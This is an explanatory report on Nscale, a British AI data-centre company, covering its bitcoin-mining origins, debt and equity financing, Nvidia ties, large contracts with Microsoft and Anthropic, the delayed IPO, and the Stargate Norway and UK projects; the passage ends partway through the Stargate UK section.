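# Nscale, the British AI data-centre company, and its Stargate projects in Norway and the UK

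## What Nscale is and how its business works

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres, fills them with GPUs (chips for training and running AI models, almost all Nvidia's) and rents out the computing power. Its largest customers are Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It was also OpenAI's building partner for Stargate Norway and Stargate UK, part of OpenAI's data-centre programme, but OpenAI has since left the Norwegian project and paused the British one. As of December 2026, most of the capacity Nscale has contracted to supply is not yet in service. By mid-November customers had agreed to pay it $105.8 billion over the coming years, only about $6.4 billion of it for capacity already in service, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Nscale had 461,000 GPUs running or under contract, of which about 50,000 were running, according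 to *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. The company lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, and it has reportedly postponed its New York share sale until 2027.

### From bitcoin mining to AI

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a Melbourne bitcoin-mining business that Josh Payne founded with Nathan Townsend. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers day and night, competing for payouts in the currency. Electricity is their main running cost, so much of the business is finding cheap power and connecting machines to it. Arkon did this in Ohio and Norway. In December 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*, Payne announced that Arkon had raised $110 million to triple its American capacity to 300 megawatts (MW, the unit of power used to measure data-centre size) and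 to start an AI cloud service from its Norwegian site. Payne said Arkon had begun that year with 30 MW in operation and ended it with 330 MW funded, much of it not yet running.

Arkon then tried to join the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a listed shell company, but the two sides abandoned the merger in November 2024. By then the AI business had its own company, which had begun publicizing itself in May 2024. The Financial Times, as quoted in Wikipedia's *NScale*, dates the company's start later, to around a $155 million funding round in December 2024, and adds that the bitcoin mining was being wound down at about the same time.

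Nscale was incorporated on 29 May 2024, according to the British company register entry found by Computer Weekly. The filing history in Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* is consistent with that date, since it includes an annual confirmation statement for 28 May 2025, the last day of the company's first year. Some accounts date Nscale to 2023, probably because of activity before its incorporation. It reportedly raised $30 million in seed money in December 2023, and the Norwegian subsidiary that runs its first site is older than Nscale itself. That subsidiary's annual accounts, Nscale Glomfjord's *Årsregnskapet for regnskapsåret 2023* (2024), include figures for 2022. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, traces the present parent company to December 2025. Since a reorganisation in May 2026, the parent has owned both Nscale and Arkon, the company from which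 Nscale was spun out.

That first site is at Glomfjord, a Norwegian town inside the Arctic Circle with plenty of hydroelectric power. According to *Nscale*, an entry in Speeda Edge's company database, the company is there because the renewable energy is among the cheapest in the world.

Payne, an Australian, is 32. He worked in coal mining before he turned to bitcoin, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* (2026). The biography in Nscale's *Stargate Norway* lists experience in capital markets, crypto mining and renewable energy deals. He also co-founded a $357 million SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money and then looks for a business to buy, in this case one in battery metals. His experience is in finding power and raising money, and the biography lists no earlier job in cloud computing. His total pay for 2025 was £17.2 million, which The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn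 IPO* (2026) described as remarkable for the head of a company of that age and size.

### From a plot of land to rent

A lobbying registration with the US Senate describes Nscale as a "Neocloud company". A neocloud mainly rents out GPUs for AI, whereas Microsoft and Amazon also sell storage, databases and many other services. Nscale prefers to call itself a "hyperscaler", the industry's word for giants such as Microsoft and Amazon. At each site, Nscale secures land and a power connection, signs a customer, borrows against the contract, buys GPUs, builds or leases the building, switches on the data centre and collects rent, in roughly that order. The steps overlap, and a failure at any of them can leave the money already spent on the others earning nothing.

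Developers secure power first because it is slow to get. Before a large data centre can connect, the local grid needs spare capacity and often a new substation. Without a connection, a developer has nothing to rent out, even if it has land and planning permission. At Madison, North Carolina, Nscale is counting on 99 MW from the utility Duke Energy. At its largest project, the Monarch campus in West Virginia, it plans to generate all the electricity on the site. This avoids the queue for the grid, but Nscale must also build a power station.

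Nscale planned 230 MW for 100,000 GPUs at Narvik in northern Norway, or 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, about as much as an electric kettle running continuously. This includes each GPU's share of the power for cooling, networking and other equipment. Nscale's working sites had a similar ratio in August 2026, with 25,000 GPUs on 55 MW, or 2.2 kilowatts each. In Iceland, where Nscale leased 15 MW for about 4,600 GPUs, the figure was 3.3 kilowatts. The ratio depends on the generation of chip, how much power a site keeps spare and what a company includes in its megawatt figure, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many chips a power supply can support.

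A bitcoin miner already has land, transformers, a power contract and a live grid connection. It can replace its mining machines with GPUs, although these need better cooling and much faster networks. Sacra's *Securing 1.2 GW Power Capacity*, an investor research paper, gives the American miner Core Scientific as an example. In 2024 Core Scientific had 1.2 gigawatts (GW, or 1,200 MW) of power under contract and said it could turn nearly 500 MW of it over to AI and similar computing. This made it a target for CoreWeave, a larger neocloud that wanted connected sites quickly. Nscale's head start was smaller. Glomfjord has 30 MW, enough for about 13,000 GPUs at Narvik's ratio of GPUs to power, and Nscale lists no data centre in Ohio, where Arkon had mined. The mine gave Nscale a working site to show customers and investors in 2024, when most of its rivals for attention had only plans, but it did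 not supply the power for the hundreds of thousands of GPUs Nscale has promised since.

Nscale next needs a customer. A customer's agreement to take capacity from a site is called offtake, though people use the term loosely. When the Norwegian industrial group Aker, Nscale's partner at Narvik, announced the project to the stock exchange, it wrote that OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which did not commit OpenAI to anything. A letter of intent is little firmer. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced one with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW in West Virginia. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*, Microsoft withdrew during the summer and Anthropic took the site instead.

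A developer needs an anchor tenant, a large customer whose contract makes it possible to finance the site. Lenders prefer take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. The lender still risks the customer being unable to pay or the site not being ready, but is much less exposed to changes in future demand for AI. Losing an anchor tenant can also harm the developer's wider business. After Microsoft reportedly dropped Nscale's main British project in October 2026, Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that the loss could endanger the entire share sale.

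Once it has a contract, the developer borrows. In February Nscale (2026) signed a $1.4 billion "delayed draw term loan", under which the lenders commit a sum at the start and the borrower draws it in instalments as bills come due. Nscale uses the money to buy GPUs for customers who have already signed, at sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, and the GPUs are the collateral. Other loans are for a single site. For Madison, Nscale arranged up to $1.2 billion to refit the building and buy GPUs and networking equipment. The site has at most 40 MW, so the loan works out at up to $30 million a megawatt, which helps explain why no neocloud can fund its growth from its own earnings. Lenders can refuse even when the customer is a good one. Rijo points out that, as of its September prospectus, Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic contract.

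Most of the money goes on chips. Planning documents put the cost of the full West Virginia campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, of which GPUs make up $47 billion, or two thirds. Nscale buys them from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder, but Nscale warned investors in a passage Dina quotes that Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority, good prices or early access to new products. If the chips arrive late, a finished building with a live power connection sits idle while interest accumulates.

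Nscale can use its own data centres or lease space in other companies' buildings. Leasing is quicker. In November 2025 Nscale agreed to take 15 MW at the Icelandic campus of Verne, a data-centre operator, and the two companies took three months to install the first 7.5 MW, according to Tech and Business' *Nscale and Verne complete first phase of AI GPU deployment in Iceland*. Building a new data centre takes years and requires dealing with planners, contractors and neighbours. Nscale bought Kontena, a maker of prefabricated data-centre modules, in July 2024 and says these modules let it add capacity faster. Even so, it does not expect the first phase in West Virginia before early 2028.

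Most of what Nscale has sold depends on building large sites itself, the part of its business where it has the least to show. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* that four of the five data centres Nscale had running in September 2026 were colocation sites, buildings that it shares with other companies. But of the 1.37 GW it has running or under contract, about 1 GW is at sites of its own. Nscale has shown that it can quickly install GPUs in other companies' buildings. In the eleven weeks or so after the end of August, it went from 25,000 GPUs to 50,000 and from five active sites to seven.

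Once the machines are installed, engineers test them, and the customer takes them over and starts paying rent. Some customers rent bare-metal clusters, which are machines without preinstalled software that they set up as they like. Others use what SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as a serverless inference service, in which Nscale manages the machines and the customer only runs models on them. Nscale has also agreed to buy Anyscale, a software firm, for about $1.65 billion so that it can sell more than hardware.

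The main danger now is delay. The Anthropic contract, for example, could end early if funding or construction falls behind, according to *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Rent does not guarantee a profit either. In the first half of 2026, Nscale took in $140.6 million and spent $189.6 million on providing the service, not counting depreciation of its chips. Some of that gap may close as sites fill up, because a data centre costs money to lease and staff before it has paying customers. Nscale's headline contract total includes the full value of each contract from the day it is signed, possibly years before the first chip runs.

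### Sites, directors and staff

Nscale has sites in Norway, the UK, Iceland, Portugal and the United States. The table is based on Nscale's *Data Centers*, which lists operating and planned capacity together.

| Country | Site | Capacity, working or planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Glomfjord | 30 MW working, room for 60 MW |
| Norway | Narvik | 230 MW planned, possibly 290 MW more |
| UK | Loughton | up to 90 MW planned |
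| Iceland | Keflavik | more than 4,600 GPUs on Verne's campus |
| Portugal | Sines | space at the Start Campus data centre, no figure |
| US | Monarch, West Virginia | 1.35 GW planned by early 2028 |
| US | Ward County, Texas | about 240 MW planned |
| US | Madison, North Carolina | 40 MW expected in 2026, partner-run |

Partners also run sites for Nscale in Oslo, Stavanger, Hayes in west London and Blönduós in Iceland, but Nscale does not state their capacity. Nscale counts Keflavik and Sines as its own data centres although both are on another operator's campus, so the division between its own sites and partners' sites is not clear-cut.

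The board has changed almost completely since the mining days. On 8 October 2025, Townsend, Payne's co-founder at Arkon, left and Øyvind Eriksen, the chief executive of Aker, joined. Three more directors left on 25 February 2026, including Philippe Sachs, who had been chairman when Nscale raised its first large round. Three much better-known people replaced them: Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and later Meta's president of global affairs; Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo who sits on the board of Berkshire Hathaway. They know politics, finance and large listed companies, which suits a business about to sell shares to the public. Clegg holds more than 900,000 Nscale shares. When Nscale (2026) announced the three appointments in March, the other directors were Payne, Eriksen, Jacob Leschly and Rael Nurick,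 whose investment firm had led the first large round.

The workforce grew from about 300 people at the start of 2026 to about 1,100 in November. Then Justin Osofsky, the chief operating officer, told staff in an internal email that Nscale would stop hiring for the next few months, except for key posts, and cut nonessential spending. The Chinese news site 观点网, in *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026), attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and links it to preparations for the share sale. One of them said the pause mainly affects back-office jobs, not jobs building the data centres.

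## How Nscale finances its data centres

Nscale pays for sites that do not yet earn rent by selling shares to private investors and then borrowing larger sums. From its seed round in 2023 to September 2026, it raised or arranged about $11 billion in shares, convertible notes and loans. It needs at least $30 billion more for one customer, Anthropic.

### Selling shares to private investors

Nscale raised its first large round, of $155 million, in December 2024 from investors including Sandton Capital Partners, according to Caproasia's *UK AI Infrastructure Startup Nscale Plans for IPO in 2026*. Sandton, the firm of Nscale director Rael Nurick, led the round. Aker led the next round, of $1.1 billion, in September 2025, contributing cash and land for the Norwegian data centre. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) put Aker's total contribution at $285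 million, for 9.3% of the company. Those terms value Nscale at about $3.1 billion ($285 million divided by 0.093).

Six days later Nscale (2025) announced another $433 million from Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia and others. This was a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which investors pay at once and receive their shares later, usually at a price based on the company's next funding round. Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led that round in March 2026, which raised $2 billion and valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, nearly five times the September figure. The $2 billion includes the $433 million from the SAFE.

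| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Series A | $155 million | Sandton Capital Partners | not known |
| September 2025 | Series B | $1.1 billion | Aker | about $3.1 billion |
| October 2025 | SAFE | $433 million | none named | none set |
| March 2026 | Series C | $2 billion, including the SAFE | Aker and 8090 Industries | $14.6 billion |
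| September 2026 | Convertible notes | $3.36 billion | Third Point | depends on the listing price |

Several of these investors have other business with Nscale. Dell and Nokia make servers and networking equipment of the kind it buys, and Blue Owl is also one of its lenders. 8090 Industries had sponsored the company that owned the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which Nscale agreed to buy in the month that 8090 co-led the Series C (Nscale, 2026). These ties make the $14.6 billion valuation weaker evidence of Nscale's worth than a price set by investors with nothing to sell to the company, though they don't show that the valuation is wrong.

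### Borrowing against chips and contracts

Selling shares reduces the existing owners' stake in the company, so neoclouds increasingly borrow instead. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes an industry-wide move towards loans from investment funds, tied to GPUs and long-term contracts. Funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led Nscale's $1.4 billion loan in February 2026. Nscale's total debt at the end of June was $137.4 million, so it had drawn at most a tenth of the loan by then.

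On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion of financing for its sites in Ward County, Texas, and Madison, North Carolina. Up to $1.2 billion is for Madison, which leaves about $1.8 billion for Texas. Both loans have investment-grade ratings, meaning that rating agencies think default is unlikely. The ratings cover the loans, not Nscale as a whole, and probably depend heavily on the tenants' ability to pay.

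Nscale also sought up to $3.5 billion from investors ahead of its planned stock market listing, including about $2 billion from Nvidia, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*. The deal closed in September at $3.36 billion. The investors, led by the hedge fund Third Point, bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when Nscale lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*, reports that noteholders will get their shares for at least 10% below the listing price. The price they pay also stops rising once the listing values Nscale above $30 billion. At the $35 billion Nscale reportedly hoped for, they would pay at least 14% less than the public.

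Nvidia was due to supply $1 billion of the $3.36 billion on 16 November, four days after Nscale's latest filing, so the filing does not show whether the money arrived.

By 30 September Nscale's debt had reached $5.5 billion, forty times the June figure. The Texas and North Carolina loans, the first $2.36 billion of notes and the debt from June add up to almost exactly that amount. This may be a coincidence, since Nscale may have drawn more of the February loan and only part of the newer ones. Either way, most of the debt is so new that the accounts published so far include very little of the interest on it.

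### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and lender

Nvidia supplies Nscale's chips and owns more than 5% of the company through warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that it received in the Series B. Its shares carry no votes. Nvidia is also a large lender to Nscale through the September convertible notes. Dina reports that Nvidia committed $2 billion to the notes, twice the amount in Nscale's first public filing. That is about 60% of the deal, although Third Point was its named leader.

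A guarantor would have to repay Nscale's other lenders if Nscale could not. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) describes Nvidia's roles in the September filing as shareholder, supplier and potential large creditor, and mentions no guarantee. In those roles, Nvidia could lose its own money if Nscale failed, but would not have to repay the other lenders.

Critics of the AI boom worry that this money goes round in a circle. Nvidia invests in a neocloud, the neocloud spends the money on Nvidia chips, and the extra sales make demand look stronger than it is. Nscale is one of many such cases, since Nvidia holds around $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, according to Stanciuc.

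The counterargument is that Nscale's rent comes from outside customers, above all Microsoft and Anthropic, who want the computing power for their own products. This is convincing for Microsoft, which can pay from the profits of its huge existing business. Anthropic is less of an outside customer, because Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it.

Nvidia is not funding most of its own sales to Nscale, since its $2 billion would pay for only about 4% of the $47 billion of chips planned for the full Monarch campus. Its support matters more as a signal to banks and funds, which may lend more readily to a company that Nvidia has backed and could become more cautious if it stopped. Nvidia's continued support became less certain on 12 November, when Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive. Dina cites a report in The Information that investors expect Nvidia to make fewer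 deals, and that its deals with Nscale depend on Nvidia keeping up its pace of investment.

### Revenue, losses and contracts

Nscale published its accounts on 18 September 2026 in an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $19.1 million in 2024, $33 million in 2025 and $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. An update on 12 November added preliminary third-quarter figures. Subtracting the first half from the nine-month totals gives third-quarter revenue of about $167 million, more than in the whole first half, and a loss of about $670 million. Some reports, including 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026), mistakenly give the nine-month loss of $1.69 billion as the third-quarter loss.

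The cost of running data centres accounts for little of Nscale's $1.02 billion loss in the first half. Nscale spent $189.6 million on providing its service and $51.3 million on product and technology, which together exceeded revenue by about $100 million. That leaves about $920 million of the loss to explain. Interest cannot have been a large part of it, because Nscale had little debt before July. Depreciation of the chips cannot have been a large part either. If 25,000 GPUs cost $50,000 each with their networking and lasted five years, they would lose about $125 million of value in six months.

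Most of the rest was probably an accounting charge that cost Nscale no cash. When a company has promised investors shares through warrants or a SAFE and its valuation rises, accounting rules can require it to record the increase in what it owes them as a loss. Nscale's valuation rose almost fivefold in the six months to March 2026. Share awards to staff can have a similar effect. In the first half of 2025, Nscale lost $368.9 million on revenue of $10.4 million, although its service and technology costs were under $16 million, which fits this explanation. If this is right, the headline loss makes Nscale's operations look worse than they are. But the operations were also losing money, and the interest on $5.5 billion of debt is still to come.

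Nscale is mainly asking investors to pay for its contracts. It reports the total value of all signed contracts and, separately, the total value of active contracts, whose capacity is already in service. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) gives the August figures in this table, and Dina gives the others.

| Date | All signed contracts | Active contracts | Active share |
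| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | $38.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $103.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $105.8 billion | $6.4 billion | 6.0% |

The active part is growing quickly from a very low base. Nscale is further along when measured in chips, with about 50,000 of 461,000 GPUs (11%) in service. Its business is also concentrated, with Microsoft and Anthropic accounting for up to $88.4 billion of the $103.4 billion in contracts in September, or about 85%.

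September's $103.4 billion in contracts, divided by 461,000 GPUs, comes to about $224,000 per GPU over the life of a contract. The average contract runs for 5.7 years, according to investor documents described in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. The rental price is therefore roughly $39,000 per GPU a year, or $4.50 for each hour of the year.

That price is an average across different generations of chip and different services, so it may not match what any one customer pays. The Energy Mag describes the figures in the documents as illustrative. The average also combines current and future business. In November the active contracts were worth about $128,000 per running GPU, a little over half the overall average, possibly because the chips already running are older models or on shorter contracts. Nscale's future income depends on newer,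 more expensive chips that it has yet to install, many of them for Anthropic.

### The Anthropic contract and the Monarch campus

Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to rent capacity at Monarch for up to $44.6 billion, Nscale's largest contract. At first, the only public sources for the deal were a stock exchange notice from Aker, which did not name the customer, and a Reuters report that identified Anthropic. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* gives the reported terms as six years and about 460 MW, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $13 million across all of Nscale's contracts.

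Monarch covers up to 2,250 acres of Mason County. In its S-1, Nscale projected up to 2 GW of power there in the first half of 2028 and about 8 GW by 2031. To serve Anthropic, Nscale must raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity, or about $65 million for each megawatt Anthropic is renting. That is more than twice what Nscale borrowed per megawatt at Madison, where the building already existed and no power station was needed.

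The contract could pay for all this, but with little to spare. If Nscale borrowed the full $30 billion at 8% interest and repaid it in equal instalments over the six years, it would owe about $6.5 billion a year and collect about $7.4 billion in rent, leaving $0.9 billion for fuel, maintenance and staff. Each extra percentage point of interest would take away roughly another $200 million a year, a large sum for a company of Nscale's size. The real financing will differ, since some of it will be equity, and Nscale would still own the campus and six-year-old chips at the end.

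Anthropic's right to leave if funding or construction falls behind makes the project harder to finance. Lenders want a firm contract before they commit $30 billion, but the contract isn't firm unless Nscale gets that money in time. Anthropic also has alternatives, having signed computing deals worth $50 billion with Fluidstack, another neocloud, and $45 billion with SpaceX, according to The Next Web.

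Monarch could bring in much more if the first building goes well, because Anthropic has options on further buildings. The two companies began a 60-day period of talks about Building 2 on 29 September. It ended on 28 November, and they do not appear to have announced an outcome. On 4 December, 东方财富网 still put Anthropic's contract at $44.6 billion, which suggests that they had not added a second building by then, though they may have extended the talks.

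Microsoft has been pulling back while Anthropic's share of the business has grown. Microsoft has left Monarch and the British site at Loughton, and has reportedly decided not to use an option to expand one of its leases. The site is probably Ward County, where, according to Sacra, Nscale leases 240 MW from Ionic Digital and Microsoft could have added 700 MW from late 2027. Giving up the option does not cancel Microsoft's existing contract, but Nscale would now have to find another tenant for the 700 MW, which is 1.5 times the capacity of Anthropic's first building.

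### The postponed share sale

Nscale had been preparing to list since at least 17 February 2026, when it filed a confidential draft with the regulator. It planned to sell up to $3 billion of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, reportedly at a valuation of up to $35 billion. Both public versions of its S-1 left the price and number of shares blank. On 10 November The Telegraph reported that executives were considering a delay, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Nscale filed the updated S-1 two days later.

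Bloomberg reported on 3 December that Nscale had postponed its IPO until 2027, most likely March, although the date could still change. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to investors' changing confidence in AI infrastructure and to obstacles at Nscale's British and Norwegian projects.

The $3 billion would cover only a tenth of the minimum $30 billion bill for Anthropic, but it matters because lenders usually expect a borrower to pay part of a project's cost itself. If they lent 80%, Nscale would have to find $6 billion, twice what it hoped to raise from the sale. The delay also keeps the September notes as debt for longer, because they turn into shares only when the listing is complete.

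The argument for valuing Nscale at $35 billion starts with its contracts, which would bring in about $18 billion a year, or about half the valuation, if all the capacity were running. Its active contracts also grew more than twelvefold between the end of 2025 and November 2026, and lenders have already put billions into its sites. Nscale says it owns or controls more than 10 GW of power, which is what its competitors find hardest to get.

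Sceptics judge Nscale by what it already has running. Its third-quarter revenue equates to about $670 million a year, so a $35 billion valuation is more than 50 times its annual revenue. Its 50,000 working GPUs use about 2.2 kilowatts each, or some 110 MW in total, which is roughly 1% of the power it claims. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company a "puny, relatively new entrant", though one that looks promising at first sight.

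The sceptics have the stronger argument about Nscale's valuation, at least for now. Nscale's contracts are real, and its customers clearly want the capacity. But a $35 billion valuation makes sense only if most of that capacity arrives roughly on time, and the largest part depends on the Monarch campus, which Nscale has neither built nor financed. A committed loan for Monarch would do more to address the sceptics' doubts than another large contract.

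## Stargate Norway and Stargate UK: what was promised and what happened

Nscale's two projects with OpenAI, in Norway and the UK, began without a binding contract. They were part of OpenAI for Countries, a scheme through which OpenAI offers to help governments obtain AI computing capacity in their own countries. Nscale would build the data centres, and OpenAI would be a possible customer.

### The plan for Narvik

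Nscale, Aker and OpenAI announced Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025. Nscale would design and build a data centre at Kvandal, outside Narvik, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker would own it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives a planned capacity of 230 MW, an ambition to add another 290 MW, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI's offer to be an initial customer was not binding, so the project had no committed tenant.

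Narvik attracted the developers because its electricity is cheap. Nscale (2025) attributed this to plentiful hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity. The lines out of northern Norway can carry only part of the region's surplus power, so producers have to sell the rest locally, which pushes the price down. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* puts the site's power at 4 to 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, against up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe. Low prices are worse for the companies selling the power. In Nordkraft's *Salg av Aker Narvik-aksjer gir tilleggsutbytte for eierne* (2025), the chairman of this local energy group described a year of extremely low prices. The board could still propose an extra dividend of 125 million kroner because Nordkraft had sold its shares in the local company Aker Narvik.

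Reports disagree about how much equity the partners committed to the first 20 MW. According to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive 'Stargate' datacentre in Norway*, each put up about $500 million, including $250 million in equity. The partners' release gives a combined total of about $1 billion, including more than $250 million in equity "on a 100% basis", meaning for the whole venture. Each partner's share of the equity was therefore about $125 million, and the remaining $750 million or so presumably came from loans. Aker's copy of the release, on the newswire MFN, has the same wording, and *Nscale Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker* (2025), from Nscale's lawyers, Winston & Strawn, also describes a $1 billion project.

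### How Microsoft took OpenAI's place

Seven weeks later, on 17 September, Aker (2025) announced the venture's binding five-year contract with Microsoft, worth about $6.2 billion, for computing power that Nscale would deliver in stages from 2026. The contract covers about 52,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to Nscale (2025). Microsoft would pay roughly $24,000 per GPU a year, well below the $39,000 average across all Nscale's contracts. At the planned 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, the chips would need about 120 MW, or just over half of the first 230 MW.

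Microsoft was therefore the main customer at Stargate Norway long before OpenAI dropped out. When the deal to form the joint venture closed in October, Aker (2025) described the Microsoft contract as the venture's anchor, alongside the project with OpenAI.

The joint venture lasted less than six months. In March 2026 Aker agreed to exchange its half for more shares in Nscale (Aker, 2026), and the companies completed the swap on 27 March. This put construction under one management, but it also tied Aker's return to all of Nscale's business, including projects far from Norway. *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026) reports that Aker's share price fell after power problems and Microsoft's withdrawal from Nscale's site in England.

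On 14 April, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional GPUs from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation at Narvik, with delivery in 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that this capacity was originally meant for OpenAI, which had held talks with Nscale but reached no agreement. Microsoft now has about 82,000 GPUs on order at a site planned for 100,000. In September, some Norwegian news reports still named OpenAI as the customer.

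Nscale arranged loans and electricity for Narvik after finding a tenant. In May, Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of committed loans from four banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency, so Norwegian taxpayers carry some of the risk. The deal allows for another $790 million to add 115 MW, but the lenders have not committed to that part. Nscale also signed a contract with Vattenfall, the Swedish state power company. It covers a significant share of the site's electricity from 2027 to 2031, according to *Nscale and Vattenfall Finalize PPA to Power Kvandal Facility in Norway* (Oladimeji, 2026).

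### What Nscale has built at Narvik

Most of the Narvik campus is still under construction, and Nscale will miss its original target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the building contractor Hent has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish in 2027. Microsoft's second batch of GPUs is also not due until 2027.

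It is less clear whether any of the site is already running. Epoch AI listed it as under construction on 24 August and projected 92 MW of computing equipment there by the last quarter of 2026. That projection, based on satellite images, company statements and chip supplies, looks optimistic given Hent's schedule. ServerNews does not name the two sites that Nscale brought into service in the autumn. Hent's first building, of 25 MW, could be one of them, since Hent won that contract before the others.

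The grid has been less of an obstacle than at many data centres. According to a licensing document from NVE, the Norwegian energy regulator, the substation next to the site was finished in 2024, a year before the Stargate announcement, and its owner had already reserved capacity on the national grid. Aker Nscale took over the site after plans for a green ammonia plant there fell through. Further growth will need more equipment, and in another document NVE permits a larger substation with two new underground cables because the existing 132-kilovolt connection has limited capacity.

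The cooling system may take longer. Nscale plans to pump cold seawater through the data centre and return it warm. Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik* reports that local politicians agreed to let Nscale study the system, provided it documents the effect on marine life and replaces a forest play area if the work damages it. The system has to be ready before production starts in 2027, but Nscale's *Planinitiativ* (2026), an early step in getting planning approval for it, is dated 19 August 2026.

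NVE also says Nscale breached the energy act by starting construction at Narvik without an analysis of how others could use the data centre's waste heat. Anyone building a data centre larger than 2 MW in Norway must get such an analysis approved before construction. NVE raised the matter in the summer, then in September ordered Nscale to deliver the analysis by 15 November or risk a fine, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). Supplying the analysis is easier than building a missing power line, but the partners had promised in July 2025 to make the heat available to local businesses, and Nscale repeated its pledge to reuse heat in March 2026.

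The Narvik schedule could slip, judging by Nscale's other large building project in Norway, at Glomfjord. Nscale admitted to Norway's public broadcaster NRK that construction there was four months late. Osgjerd and Strøm cite Bloomberg, which attributed the delay to repeated leaks, technical problems and a fire.

### Support and opposition in northern Norway

*Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026) describes the mood in Norway as mostly welcoming, although municipalities would prefer industries that create more jobs per megawatt. Many of the project's most visible supporters stand to gain from it. UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, has a ten-year AI research agreement with Aker Nscale. Nordkraft sold its shares and then formed a company with Nscale to manage the data-centre facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. The head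 of Hent's parent company promises jobs, skills and work for local suppliers.

Viseth describes the opposition as mainly local and similar to the campaigns against wind farms. Some of the same people are involved because they fear data centres will create pressure to build more turbines. Rødt, a left-wing party, has already taken up the cause. Opponents also object to foreign ownership; Nscale has its headquarters in London and a holding company in the Netherlands.

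The opponents' case gets stronger as Nscale's plans grow. Nscale has applied for 1,800 MW of grid capacity in Norway, all in the county of Nordland, including up to 1,000 MW at Hemnes. Viseth calculates that the full 1,800 MW would use 12.4 terawatt-hours a year, almost 9% of Norway's electricity consumption, though she does not expect Nscale to get all of it. A single 230 MW site can use power that the region has trouble exporting. But 1,800 MW could use up the surplus that makes the power cheap, and households would then pay more too. Stian Jenssen, who runs Nscale's Scandinavian business, replies that if Norway doesn't use the capacity at Hemnes, the economic benefits could go to Sweden.

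### Stargate UK and its pause

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit to Britain and the day before the first Microsoft contract at Narvik. Its partners were Nscale and Nvidia. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says the company will "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. This offer was vaguer and much smaller than the Norwegian one. At Narvik's ratio of power to GPUs, 8,000 GPUs would need about 18 MW and 31,000 about 71 MW.

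The British project also had a narrower purpose. OpenAI wanted to run its models inside the UK for customers who care which country's law applies to their data, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. It expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle in one of the government's AI Growth Zones.

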